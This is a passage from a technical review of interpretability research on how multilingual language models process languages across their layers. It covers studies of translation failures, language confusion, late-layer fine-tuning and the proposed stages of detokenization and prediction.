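Bayazit and colleagues tested no interventions and had no known correct answer to check the probes against. They can show that the raw lens and the mixture disagree, but not which is closer to what the model does. To find out, researchers could take a Chinese prompt on which the probes disagree and remove the direction for the English word from the middle vector. In a separate run, they could instead remove the direction that separates English prompts from Chinese ones. If removing the English word's direction made the Chinese answer worse, later layers would depend on something the raw lens had correctly detected.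 If only removing the language direction affected the answer, the mixture would have identified the more important signal.

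## Does the layout explain why models fail in some languages?

If the middle layers reach an answer that is much the same in every language, and the late layers express it in the output language, some errors should arise in that last step, after the model has reached the right answer. In those cases, the right answer should be decodable from the middle layers, often in English, even though the output is wrong. If it isn't decodable at any layer, the error probably has another cause, such as a failure to process the prompt correctly.

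### Right answers that disappear

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count these lost answers in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that much of the poor output in less common languages comes from the model failing to translate an answer it has already found. To test this, they took 400 concepts, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to list the words for each concept in 36 languages. They then had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each of these languages.

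The researchers applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. To decode words of several tokens, they added the model's own output tokens to the prompt one at a time and applied the lens again at each step. An intermediate layer counted as correct if its word matched a listed translation in any language except the source language. For example, when the task was to translate the Spanish "lento" ("slow") into Uzbek, one late layer decoded to "chậm", the Vietnamese word for "slow", which counts. The final layer had to give a listed word in the target language. The share of failures that they assign to the last step is

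translation loss proportion = (words right at some earlier layer − words right at the final layer) / (words wrong at the final layer)

If a model gets 300 of 400 words right at some earlier layer and 200 right at the end, the proportion is 100/200, or 50 percent.

The proportion exceeded 50 percent for 65 percent of the language pairs in Aya and 78 percent in Llama. It was highest for target languages that the models write poorly, reaching 91 percent for Llama's translations from Spanish into Marathi. For languages such as German and Portuguese, the models usually converted the answer successfully, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from earlier layers. When the target was English, there was little or no separate translation step.

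The source language also made a difference:

| Source language | Aya: right at some earlier layer | Aya: failures assigned to the last step | Llama: failures assigned to the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 85% | 72% | 68% |
| Hindi | 76% | 60% | 58% |
| Telugu | 25% | 18% | 52% |

Aya's intermediate layers rarely produced the right meaning of a Telugu word, so it had few correct answers to lose before the output. In a check on four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B was right at intermediate layers about as often as the smaller Llama but gave more correct final answers. A large share of the 70B model's failures still came from the last step, turning a correct intermediate answer into a correct final one.

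These percentages are probably too high, because the test is much easier to pass at an intermediate layer. Based on the average number of translations Bafna and colleagues list, an intermediate output can match any of about 200 words per concept when the source is Spanish, with nine chances to match. The final answer must match one of about two words in Marathi, or one or two in Catalan. Aya had its highest proportion in Catalan (82 percent, from Spanish). A correct synonym missing from the list would count as a translation failure. The scoring rule also doesn't exclude copying, so the Spanish "casa" ("house") would count as a correct intermediate answer because Portuguese and Italian have the same word.

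The intermediate answers also partly depended on the target language. With Spanish as the source language, Aya's intermediate accuracy was 33 points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic, so accuracy would still be lower for Amharic even if the last step were perfect.

### Facts that a model gets right only in English

A model may answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, which researchers call *cross-lingual factual inconsistency*. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B is asked in Chinese about the capital of Canada. Its intermediate layers decode to "Ottawa", but it answers 多伦多 ("Toronto").

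The researchers collected 2,619 facts in 17 languages and tested Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M on the languages each model supports. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the correct answer among all tokens, both in the language of the question and in English. When the model answered correctly, both versions of the answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12 in Llama-2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. The English version then began to fall at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM (88% and 79% of the way through the layers), while the version in the question's language kept rising.

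When the model answered incorrectly, the correct answer rose through the middle layers in much the same way, but a wrong answer in the language of the question overtook it near the end. These curves are averages, supplemented by individual examples, so they don't show how many errors followed this pattern.

To correct the errors, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a single linear function. For Llama-2, it estimates the final vector from the vector at layer 30:

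h₃₂ ≈ W · h₃₀ + b

They fitted one function per language, using 25 correctly answered questions for each type of fact. A function learned only from successes should convert the answer in the usual way, without the errors that the original layers sometimes add. It raised average accuracy more than fine-tuning on a similar number of examples:

| Model | Original | Linear function | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
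| Llama-2-7B | 71.5% | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.2% | 51.7% | 31.7% |

However, the function also improved the answers to English questions, from 81.4 to 85.1 percent in Llama-2 and from 46.8 to 58.2 percent in BLOOM. Those answers need no conversion out of English, so at least part of the gain must come from something else. Llama-2 gained over 7 points each in Chinese and Japanese, about twice its gain in English, which suggests that some of the benefit does come from better conversion between languages. The test set also included the questions used to fit the function, which may have inflated the results.

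The two versions of the answer diverge at layer 28, but the function starts from layer 30. It can therefore improve the output without changing the layers where the divergence begins.

### Right answers in the wrong language

*Language confusion* occurs when a model uses a language the user did not want. The user may name the desired language or imply it by writing in that language. The wrong language can take up a whole response, a line or a single word. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced the term and a benchmark for the problem.

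Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied a version of Llama-3-8B that had learned to follow instructions mostly in English. Across 15 languages, only 37 percent of its responses had every line in the right language, and for Hindi the figure was 8 percent. A version with multilingual instruction tuning reached 97 percent.

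The researchers applied the tuned lens just before the first token in the wrong language. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the model went on to use the right language. In successful responses, tokens in the right language overtook English in the last few layers, while in the others English remained dominant. Replacing the first wrong token with the one that the multilingual version chose raised the share of fully correct responses from 37 to 69 percent, so a single token can determine the language of much of what follows.

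Nie and colleagues then looked for feed-forward neurons that made the wrong token more likely, and switched off the 100 whose importance fell most after multilingual tuning. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36 to 78 percent across the 14 non-English languages, and scores on two tests of general language ability fell by at most 1.5 points.

Most of the important neurons were in the last layers, but the method favours these layers. It measures how much a neuron would raise the token's probability if its output went directly to the unembedding, so an early neuron that influences the language through later layers could have a low score.

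### What happens when only the last layers change?

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, separate two kinds of failure. In a *language consistency bottleneck*, the answer is right but in the wrong language. In a *multilingual transfer bottleneck*, the language is right but the answer is wrong, although the model can often solve the same problem in English. They asked Qwen-3-32B multiple-choice exam questions and told it to reason and answer in the language of the question:

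| Language of the question | Responses in that language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 77% |
| Spanish | 0.3% | 76% |
| French | 0.9% | 73% |
| Hindi | 69% | 34% |
| Arabic | 48% | 6% |

For Spanish and French, the problem is almost entirely the language of the response. Hindi and Arabic also have a large drop in accuracy, which a change in the response language would not explain. Accuracy in Arabic is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model may also have failed to answer in a usable form.

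The researchers then used the logit lens to find which language each layer decoded to, and measured the cosine between the average vectors of translated prompts. In Qwen-3-32B, the layers decoded mostly to English up to about layer 55 of 64, a relative depth of 0.86. The vectors for English and the other languages were very similar from layer 6 to layer 55, with cosines of about 0.9 to 0.99, and then diverged slightly. BLOOM-7.1B also had very similar vectors in its middle layers, but those layers decoded to almost no English. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Tamo and colleagues did not subtract the similarity of unrelated prompts, so the high cosines alone are weak evidence of shared meaning.

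On the basis of this analysis, they fine-tuned only the last layers. The main text says they tuned the last layer of BLOOM and the last two of Qwen, while the appendix recommends three for Qwen. The training data came from 2,500 business questions in five languages, with written reasoning in the language of the question. For Qwen, this meant changing 1.5 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. The table gives the share of responses in the right language, followed by the score on the task:

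| Test for Qwen-3-32B | Before | All layers tuned | Last layers tuned | Random layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with English instructions | 8% / 61% | 99.9% / 79% | 99.6% / 74% | 98% / 2% |
| Mathematics | 66% / 67% | 99% / 91% | 99% / 87% | 66% / 0.1% |
| Reading | 81% / 56% | 100% / 58% | 99.8% / 56% | 47% / 0.4% |
| Reading with wrong English answers in the prompt | 42% / 16% | 76% / 18% | 98% / 18% | 38% / 0% |

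Tuning only the last layers improved language consistency about as much as tuning the whole model, or more, but raised accuracy on exam questions and mathematics somewhat less. In BLOOM, it raised language consistency on the exam questions from 29 to 99 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 21 percent, compared with 34 percent after full fine-tuning. This supports distinguishing the two failures, at least on that test.

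Some of Qwen's improvement had nothing to do with language. Its accuracy on mathematics in English rose from 66 to 96 percent, although it was already responding in English before the training. The training may have taught it a better way to set out its reasoning or answers. However, its reading score in Hindi fell from 30 to 17 percent.

The comparison with random layers is weak evidence that the last layers are special, because the randomly tuned models no longer worked at all. Tuning only the last four layers of Qwen for five rounds also reduced accuracy to 2 percent, while tuning the last five for the same time left it at 58 percent, so the training procedure itself was unstable. A fairer comparison would tune an equally large block of early or middle layers, with settings under which the model still works.

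Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers kept their similarity across languages after tuning. This follows from the design, because those layers had the same weights as before and received the same input for the same prompt.

### Does a late repair mean a late fault?

Everything a model computes passes through its last layers, so a change there can compensate for an earlier mistake. In the earlier toy model, the 5 in the middle vector (1, 0, 5) marks the prompt as Chinese, and a later layer multiplies it by 0.8 and adds the result to the score of "花".

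Suppose an early layer wrongly writes 0.5 instead of 5. The later layer then adds only 0.4 instead of 4, so "花" scores 2.4 against 3 for "flower", and the model answers "flower". A researcher could restore the answer "花" by retraining the later layer to multiply by 8, even though the fault is in the early layer.

The same reasoning applies to the linear function, the 100 neurons and the tuned last layers. Each shows that a change near the end can correct the output and that the vectors arriving there contain enough information for the correction, but not that the error began there. With language confusion, the lens shows a difference only in the last few layers, but Qian and Scherrer could switch Gemma's output to English by patching a middle layer, so the signal that determines the output language may appear much earlier than the words do.

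Patching, which copies a model's internal vectors from a successful run into a failed one, can help locate the fault. If a vector copied into a middle layer corrects the output, the later layers work when they receive good input. This happened for many questions in Qian and Scherrer's reading comprehension test, which suggests that those failures began before the later layers. However, the answers were single letters, so the test didn't show whether the later layers can convert an answer into another language.

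### Failures that begin earlier

Aya's results for Telugu suggest that errors can start with the input. *Paths Not Taken* identifies another early failure, in the recall of facts. For some questions in languages other than English, the model never retrieves the correct English answer, so better translation in the late layers does not help. The study traces this to a recall mechanism that works for English prompts, but the model underuses it for prompts in other languages. These failures still fit a layout with shared middle layers, but the input does not lead the model to the shared answer.

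*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models that write out their reasoning, which can misread the question, reason badly or fail to express the answer. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) isolates misreading with versions of Qwen3 that were each trained to reason in one language. The researchers gave each version the same problems in English and in its own language, and it reasoned in its own language both times. Every non-English version scored higher on the English questions, although its training to reason in its own language had included no English. The difference was about four times as large for Swahili as for the European languages. Weak conversion at the output cannot explain this difference, because only the language of the question changed.

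Experiments on partly trained models also suggest that the early layers matter. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) inserted blocks of layers from a fully trained 24-layer model into earlier versions of the same model. Every combination that included the trained bottom block, layers 0 to 9, improved word translation to some extent. The trained middle block, layers 10 to 15, did not help on its own. Better middle layers may help little until the layers below give them suitable input. Similarly, in the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, split Arabic words weakened the shared circuits.

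Training methods that act on the whole model may address more than one of these failures. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make two models answer factual questions more consistently across 12 languages. It found signs that the method made the models less specialised by language, which would be consistent with languages sharing more of their representations. If so, at least some of the change went beyond how the models put a finished answer into words.

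## What general stages of depth have been proposed, and on what evidence?

An attempt to make individual neurons easier to interpret, rather than research on translation, produced the idea that a model joins word fragments in its early layers and turns meanings back into tokens in its late ones. Later studies turned this idea into a general scheme for how models process text, and tested it almost entirely on English.

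### Readable neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to design a model in which fewer neurons respond to several unrelated things. They replaced the fixed function that a feed-forward layer applies to its neurons with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs, and the function multiplies each input by its own softmax value. Strong inputs therefore suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single strong input in (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps almost all of its strength, but four equal inputs of 1 shrink to a quarter each. This favors representing a concept with one strongly active neuron over spreading it across many.

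In blinded tests, the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35 to 60 percent, with a smaller gain in the largest models. The explainable neurons differed by depth. Those in early layers often responded to words that the tokenizer had split into several tokens, such as "Libertarian" ("Libert" and "arian"). Those in the middle layers responded to more abstract features, and those in late layers helped turn abstract concepts back into tokens.

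Elhage and colleagues called the early step de-tokenization. The late layers must do the reverse, re-tokenization, because a model can only output one token at a time.

This evidence shows what the neurons respond to, but not what the model would lose without them. It also leaves out the 40 percent of neurons that nobody could quickly explain. The new function may hide some features, because a concept spread over many neurons can remain as small activations that a later normalization step enlarges again.

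### What happens when a layer is missing?

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, started from interventions instead. They either deleted one layer, so that the vector passed through unchanged, or ran two neighbouring layers in the wrong order:

deletion: hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁

swap: h′ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ₊₁(hⱼ₋₁), then hⱼ₊₁ = h′ + fⱼ(h′)

They did this at every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Their other measurements cover 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi. The text came from the Pile, a large, mostly English collection.

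Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original next-token accuracy. The damage was greatest at the first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, leaving them spread thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly made the same predictions as before. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two middle layers did even less.

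The residual stream helps explain this. Suppose eight middle layers each add 1 to the score of the right token, and another token has a score of 5. Without one of those layers, the right token still scores higher, 7 to 5. Swapping two of them keeps both contributions, as long as neither layer depends much on the other. Deleting the first layer is different because every later layer then receives a kind of vector that it never got in training.

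The collapse therefore shows that later layers depend on the first one, but not what the first one does. The middle layers could be robust because several of them contribute to the same prediction, so their robustness does not show that they do nothing. Lad and colleagues needed other measurements to find out what happens at each depth.

### The four stages

They call the first stage *detokenization*. If early layers assemble words, their attention heads should attend mostly to nearby tokens. They do, and this pattern weakens with depth. In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers also found an early head that seems to join word fragments. They gave the model 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed a word, such as "circumnavigate". At the word's final token, this head attended most strongly to the word's first token, but not when the last four tokens were unrelated.

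In the next stage, *feature engineering*, the model builds features that represent meaning. The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. The logit lens still showed high entropy in the first half of the layers, so the vectors contained information about meaning before they clearly favoured any next token.

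*Prediction ensembling* begins at about the midpoint. From there, the lens's predictions become more certain and move closer to the final ones. *Prediction neurons*, which raise the scores of a few particular tokens, also become more common. The researchers found these neurons from the weights alone. If w is the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active, then

U · w

gives its direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. For a prediction neuron, most of these effects are close to zero and a few are large and positive. For a *suppression neuron*, the few large effects are negative. The density of prediction neurons peaks about 85 percent of the way through the model.

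Ensembling is the idea that many neurons contribute to a prediction together. To test it, the researchers trained classifiers on neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several prediction neurons did better than those that used only one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But the classifiers only had to answer one yes-or-no question, whereas the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

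In roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become less common and suppression neurons outnumber them. The feed-forward layers also make their largest changes to the residual stream near the end. Lad and colleagues call this stage *residual sharpening* and propose that it removes features that are no longer needed and lowers the scores of unlikely tokens. They tested the effect of running each layer twice within a block of five, and found that the final prediction became more certain when the block was in the second half of the model. Repeating layers 80 to 90 percent of the way through also improved scores on standard tests.

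### Which boundaries rest on interventions?

Deletion alone separates the sensitive ends of a model from its robust middle. The divisions between the four stages depend on a mixture of evidence:

| Boundary | Evidence from the unaltered model | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization to feature engineering | Attention becomes less local, and classifiers for word meaning improve | Deleting or moving the first layer is catastrophic |
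| Feature engineering to prediction ensembling, at about 50% | The lens becomes more certain, and prediction neurons appear | Swapped layers behave differently in the two halves of two models |
| Prediction ensembling to residual sharpening, at about 90% | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and feed-forward outputs grow | Repeating layers in the second half makes predictions more certain |

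The intervention distinguishes the first layer from the others, but it does not show where detokenization, the first stage, ends. Repeating layers has a similar effect throughout the second half of the model, so it does not show that the last stage begins at 90 percent of the depth.

The midpoint boundary has a different weakness, because both the lens and the method for finding prediction neurons use U. The neuron method misses neurons that act through later layers, and the lens can give flat readings even where information about the answer is already present. Part of the change at the midpoint may therefore come from the vectors becoming easier to decode with U, rather than from the model starting to predict there.

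The swaps are better evidence here because they do not involve U. Lad and colleagues compared what the feed-forward layers of Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL add to the residual stream before and after a swap. In the feature-engineering stage, a layer moved one place earlier added something similar to what the layer it replaced would have added. In the second half, a moved layer behaved more as it had before the swap, and its output was almost perpendicular to those of its neighbours. This suggests that neighbouring layers do overlapping work in the first part of the model and become more specialised later. It is evidence of a real change around the midpoint, though only in two models of similar size.

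In a rival view, often called iterative inference, every layer slightly improves the same prediction. The robustness of the middle layers fits this view well, but the differences between the ends and the middle, and between the two halves after a swap, are harder to explain if all layers do the same kind of work.

### How do fragments become a word?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, later tested detokenization in more detail by artificially splitting English words that a model's tokenizer keeps whole. For example, they gave Llama-2-7B the word "table" as "ta" and "ble". Near the end of the model, they then measured the cosine between the vector at the last fragment and the vector for the whole word, which they call *canonicity*.

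A high value means that the model has rebuilt its own representation of the word, which also affects what it writes next. For the fifth of words with the highest canonicity, the model's most probable next token was the same as for the whole word in 78 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued with words like "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

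To find out which parts of the model do this, Busigin and Pinter made pairs of words that share one fragment, in which the model rebuilds one word well and the other badly:

| Shared fragment | Rebuilt well | Rebuilt badly | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | What attention can bring from the first fragment |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | The vector at the last fragment itself |

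They patched parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap to the successful word each patch closed. Before layer 1, the second of the model's 32 layers, patching at the last fragment had no effect. When the words shared their last fragment, patching the attention output at layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap. When they shared their first fragment, the same patch closed only 1 percent, but patching the feed-forward output at layer 1 closed 53 percent.

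Attention in this layer thus seems to bring in a signal from the preceding fragment, which the feed-forward block then combines with the fragment at the current position. Three of the layer's 32 attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Their output is still far from a representation of the whole word, since its average cosine with the initial vector for that word is only 0.053.

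Because attention also carries information between ordinary words, the researchers repeated the test with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". With a measure suited to both cases, patching closed 6 percent of the gap for the phrases and 51 percent for the split words, so most of the effect is specific to joining the fragments of a word.

Busigin and Pinter argue against the idea that the feed-forward block looks up the whole word in something like a stored list, rather than computing it from its parts, because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the block's output up and down. This argument is weaker than the patching results, because a lookup that either finds an entry or does not could also produce a smooth change. Suppose the vector before the block is (1, 0), the block looks up (0, 1) and adds it, and the whole word is (1, 1). Multiplying the looked-up vector by 0, 0.5, 1 and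 2 gives cosines of 0.71, 0.95, 1 and 0.95 with the whole word.

Words split into more fragments take more layers to process. For words of two fragments, patching the full vector at the last fragment closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2. For words of six fragments, this took until layer 6, which is less than a fifth of the way through the model. The fragments in between pass the signal along, each over two or three layers. Damaging these middle fragments lowered canonicity at the last one, by up to 21 percent in words of five fragments.

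### Can the weights show the same process?

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for detokenization without running a model at all. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a vector e for the token and a vector p for its position in the text. Apart from normalization, the score that decides how strongly an attention head at token i reads from an earlier token j is

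s = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)

W and b come from the head's weights, and vectors are transposed where the multiplication requires it. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term eᵢWeⱼ depends only on the two tokens, while pᵢWpⱼ and b·pⱼ depend only on their positions.

The token term often favours fragments that belong together. For "iens", the highest-scoring earlier token in two of the heads is "sap", which makes "sapiens". For "tarian", one head ranks "Liber" first. Another head does the same with names, favouring "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" before "Jackson". The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens, whatever they are. Together, the two kinds of term are what a head needs to find the other part of a word.

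Only some heads work this way. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token term separates tokens that form a known pair from those that don't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best of the 12 heads scored 0.88, but four scored below 0.5.

This method needs no example texts, so the results cannot depend on a favourable choice of prompts. But the weights show only where attention tends to be directed, not whether the model succeeds in building a word from the information there. The patching experiments provide that evidence, though for different models.

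### Does the depth of detokenization vary?

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Detokenization was concentrated in the first 6 to 30 percent of layers, depending on the model, so in some it extends past the early layers as this report defines them.

The difference matched how each model represents word order. Some models, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Others, like Llama, use a rotary encoding, which gives attention heads direct access to the distance between two tokens. The rotary models closed 80 percent of the gap within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned positions took 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a third method based on distance, fell in between.

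The researchers suggest that a head can find the preceding token in one step if it has access to distances, whereas a model with absolute positions must first compute them. They have not tested this explanation. It is complicated slightly by GPT-2, where Kamoda and colleagues found a preference for nearby tokens in the first layer, though that preference may be too imprecise to pick out the immediately preceding token. Training otherwise identical models with each kind of encoding would be a more direct test.

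In Llama-2-7B, a simple classifier at layer 2 could also distinguish words that the early layers rebuilt well from words they rebuilt badly. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 94 percent of the time for isolated words and 97 percent for words in sentences. The test left out the middle 60 percent of words, which would have been harder to classify.

### How firm are the stages?

A model can begin to represent broad context in the same layer where it begins to join word fragments. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. The method combines the outputs of several attention heads to approximate a summary of that text, then uses the model's weights to identify the neurons that respond to the summary.

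This also conflicts with Lad and colleagues' claim that the first layer's output depends only on the current token. The patching results in Llama-2-7B are consistent with that claim, because no useful information about the preceding fragment had arrived before layer 1. In GPT-2, however, the first layer already attends to related tokens and responds to context, so the claim may hold for some models but does not hold in general.

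The later stages also differ between models. In the most capable Phi models, almost 15 percent of the neurons in a layer can be prediction neurons and 25 percent suppression neurons, at least three times the density in Pythia and five times that in GPT-2. According to the swap experiments, attention heads in the second half of the network become more alike in GPT-2 but more distinct in Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest that having more layers lets GPT-2 change more gradually, but they did not isolate the cause of these differences.

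They also acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average path. For instance, a word that enters as a single token has no fragments to join, so the early layers may be free to do other work on it. The version published at NeurIPS, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes the scheme as a hypothesis.

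The evidence for detokenization is also limited because Busigin and Pinter could only test words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, since they needed the whole word for comparison. This excludes the words for which detokenization matters most, such as rare words, technical terms and most unusual names, which always enter the model in pieces. They also tested only English words, and in many other languages a much larger share of ordinary vocabulary enters in pieces.

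## Does the multilingual layout fit the general stages?

The general stages come from experiments on English text, while the three-part layout comes from translation, recall and other multilingual tasks. If both describe the same steps, models should assemble words, determine the content and convert it into a token at similar depths in both kinds of experiment. They mostly do, but both schemes are loose enough to fit many results, and some multilingual findings have no counterpart among the general stages.

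### The depths side by side

| Event | Model | Relative depth | Where researchers looked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments form a word | twelve models | 0.06–0.30 | last fragment of an English word | Busigin and Pinter |
| Output language takes effect | Llama-2-7B | 0.38 | end of the prompt | Dumas and colleagues |
| Concept takes effect | Llama-2-7B | 0.50 | end of the prompt | Dumas and colleagues |
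| Output switches to English | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.41, 0.47, 0.56 | end of the prompt | *Language Defaults Before Content* |
| Content takes effect | same three | 0.44, 0.50, 0.59 | end of the prompt | same |
| Final target language takes effect | same three | 0.75, 0.71, 0.88 | end of the prompt | same |
| Prediction neurons appear, then peak | GPT-2, Pythia and others | 0.50, 0.85 | the model's weights | Lad and colleagues |
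| Suppression neurons outnumber them | same | about 0.90 | the model's weights | same |

These rows don't all measure the same thing. Busigin and Pinter treat a word as assembled once a patch closes 80 percent of the gap between a badly rebuilt word and a well rebuilt one. To locate the final target language, *Language Defaults Before Content* counts letters that only one of two related languages uses, such as Norwegian æ and ø against Swedish ä and ö. The onset is the median layer at which the new language's letters make up at least half of those counted. This median excludes the large majority of outputs, which never switched.

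The token positions differ too. Llama-2-7B has mostly rebuilt a two-fragment word by layer 2, and the concept takes effect at the end of the prompt at about layer 16. The model isn't necessarily still processing the word during the fourteen layers in between, because information about the word may not have reached the last token yet.

Relative depth is also a poor scale for word assembly. The Pythia models with 16, 24 and 32 layers all reach the 80 percent mark at layer 3, at relative depths of 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, and GPT-2 XL, with 48, both reach it at layer 7. The two OPT models are an exception, reaching it at layer 7 of 24 and layer 10 of 32. In most of these families, assembly takes roughly the same number of layers whatever the model's size, so deeper models finish it at a smaller relative depth. English words, by contrast, appear around the middle of Llama-2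 whether it has 32, 40 or 80 layers.

### What lines up

Both schemes have the same order of events. Llama-2-7B has mostly reassembled even a six-fragment English word by layer 6, and Dumas and colleagues found nothing specific to the translation at the end of the prompt before about layer 11.

Lad and colleagues found that in the middle layers, vectors contain more and more information about meaning, while the logit lens shows little progress towards a next token. Llama-2 shows the same pattern when it translates. From layer 12, patching can change the output language, but the logit lens shows no sensible candidate for the next token until around layer 16.

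In Llama-2-70B, the Chinese word overtakes the English one at a relative depth of about 0.89. This falls between the depth where prediction neurons peak (0.85) and the depth where suppression neurons begin to outnumber them (about 0.90). This close agreement is weak evidence because the neuron counts come from other models, none with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

Lad and colleagues connect their stages to the multilingual layout by citing Wendler and colleagues' input, concept and output spaces as earlier evidence of phases. They also speculate that the second half of a model mirrors the first, because early layers combine the parts of a compound word and later layers have to produce those parts one token at a time. Translation from French to Chinese would be an example, since early layers would combine fragments of French words and later layers would produce the bytes of a Chinese character.

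### What happens with an English prompt?

Some features of the multilingual layout also appear when the whole text is in English, so other languages cannot be the reason for them.

In Llama-2's translations, the entropy of the lens's output stays near 14 bits until the midpoint of the layers. Lad and colleagues also found high entropy in the first half of their models on mostly English text, so it may not be a sign that the model is converting a foreign language into something shared. Part of it may come from the lens being poorly suited to early layers, which is why *The Latin Substrate* used it only on the last ten.

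The large feed-forward changes near the end are not specific to other languages either, since Lad and colleagues found them in all eleven models they checked.

English text should lack the change from an English candidate to one in another language. Two of the measurements that Lad and colleagues used could show this change, because entropy and distance from the final prediction would come apart. Suppose a middle layer gives "flower" 90 percent, "花" 5 percent and one other token 5 percent. The entropy is 0.57 bits, so the lens looks confident. If the final layer also gives "flower" 90 percent and leaves the other two unchanged, the two predictions are identical and their divergence is

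D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)) = 0

where P is the final prediction and Q the intermediate one. If the final layer instead gives "花" 90 percent and "flower" 5 percent, the entropy is still 0.57 bits, but

D = 0.90 · log(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.90) + 0 = 2.46

with natural logarithms. On English text, both quantities should fall together after the midpoint. On Chinese text, entropy should fall first and D only near the end. Lad and colleagues did not run their measurements on other languages separately.

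*OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building a language model for Southeast Asia, reports lens readings that fit this prediction. In a Chinese cloze task, two 7-billion-parameter models leaned weakly and unstably towards English at layer 20, English was dominant around layer 24, and Chinese took over in deeper layers. The English phase appeared at checkpoints throughout training. At layer 30, the model trained only on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) shifted to Chinese more gradually than the other model, and Chinese overtook English only late in training. The depth of the final switch to Chinese therefore seems to depend on the training data.

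A late change of candidate can happen in English too. Lad and colleagues cite earlier findings that models sometimes abandon the correct token for a wrong one in the final layers, and in some Pythia models the entropy rises again at the end. A model could also switch to a synonym, such as from "big" to "large". A baseline would therefore compare how often the candidate changes to a synonym in English text with how often it changes to a translation in Chinese text. Bafna and colleagues provide a partial baseline, since they found little or no separate translation step when the target language was English.

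*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* compares how multilingual models answer factual questions with earlier results for English models. In both kinds of model, information about the subject flows to the last token in the later layers, and the model then extracts the answer there. In multilingual models, however, late feed-forward and attention layers both take part in the extraction. Information about the output language also reaches the last token before the answer. Studies of English alone could hardly detect this step, because the language never varies.

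### What the general stages leave open

In the general scheme, the model builds features first and predictions later, but the scheme doesn't specify when the model should settle on the output language. The output language could count as a feature of the task, which the model builds in its middle layers along with features of the content. The onsets of 0.47 and 0.50 in Gemma would then both belong to feature engineering. However, they are only one layer apart, and the scheme would fit equally well if content came first.

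Further measurements from *Language Defaults Before Content* support the idea that language and content are two features in the same vector. The switch to English came at layer 16, and at layer 17 the vector from the right sentence began to score higher on overlap than one from a different sentence (36.1 versus 31.8). The content adds to the language signal without replacing it. Sparse features common to at least 90 percent of the good runs fell from 76 percent of total activation at layer 16 to 57 percent at layer 17, as sentence-specific features gained weight.

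The order also depends on the task and the model's design. Factual recall also involves a relation, which appears before the language in decoders but together with it in mT5. Lad and colleagues allow for such differences and mention that factual recall may proceed differently. This flexibility makes their scheme hard to refute with any one task, but also limits what it can explain about multilingual models.

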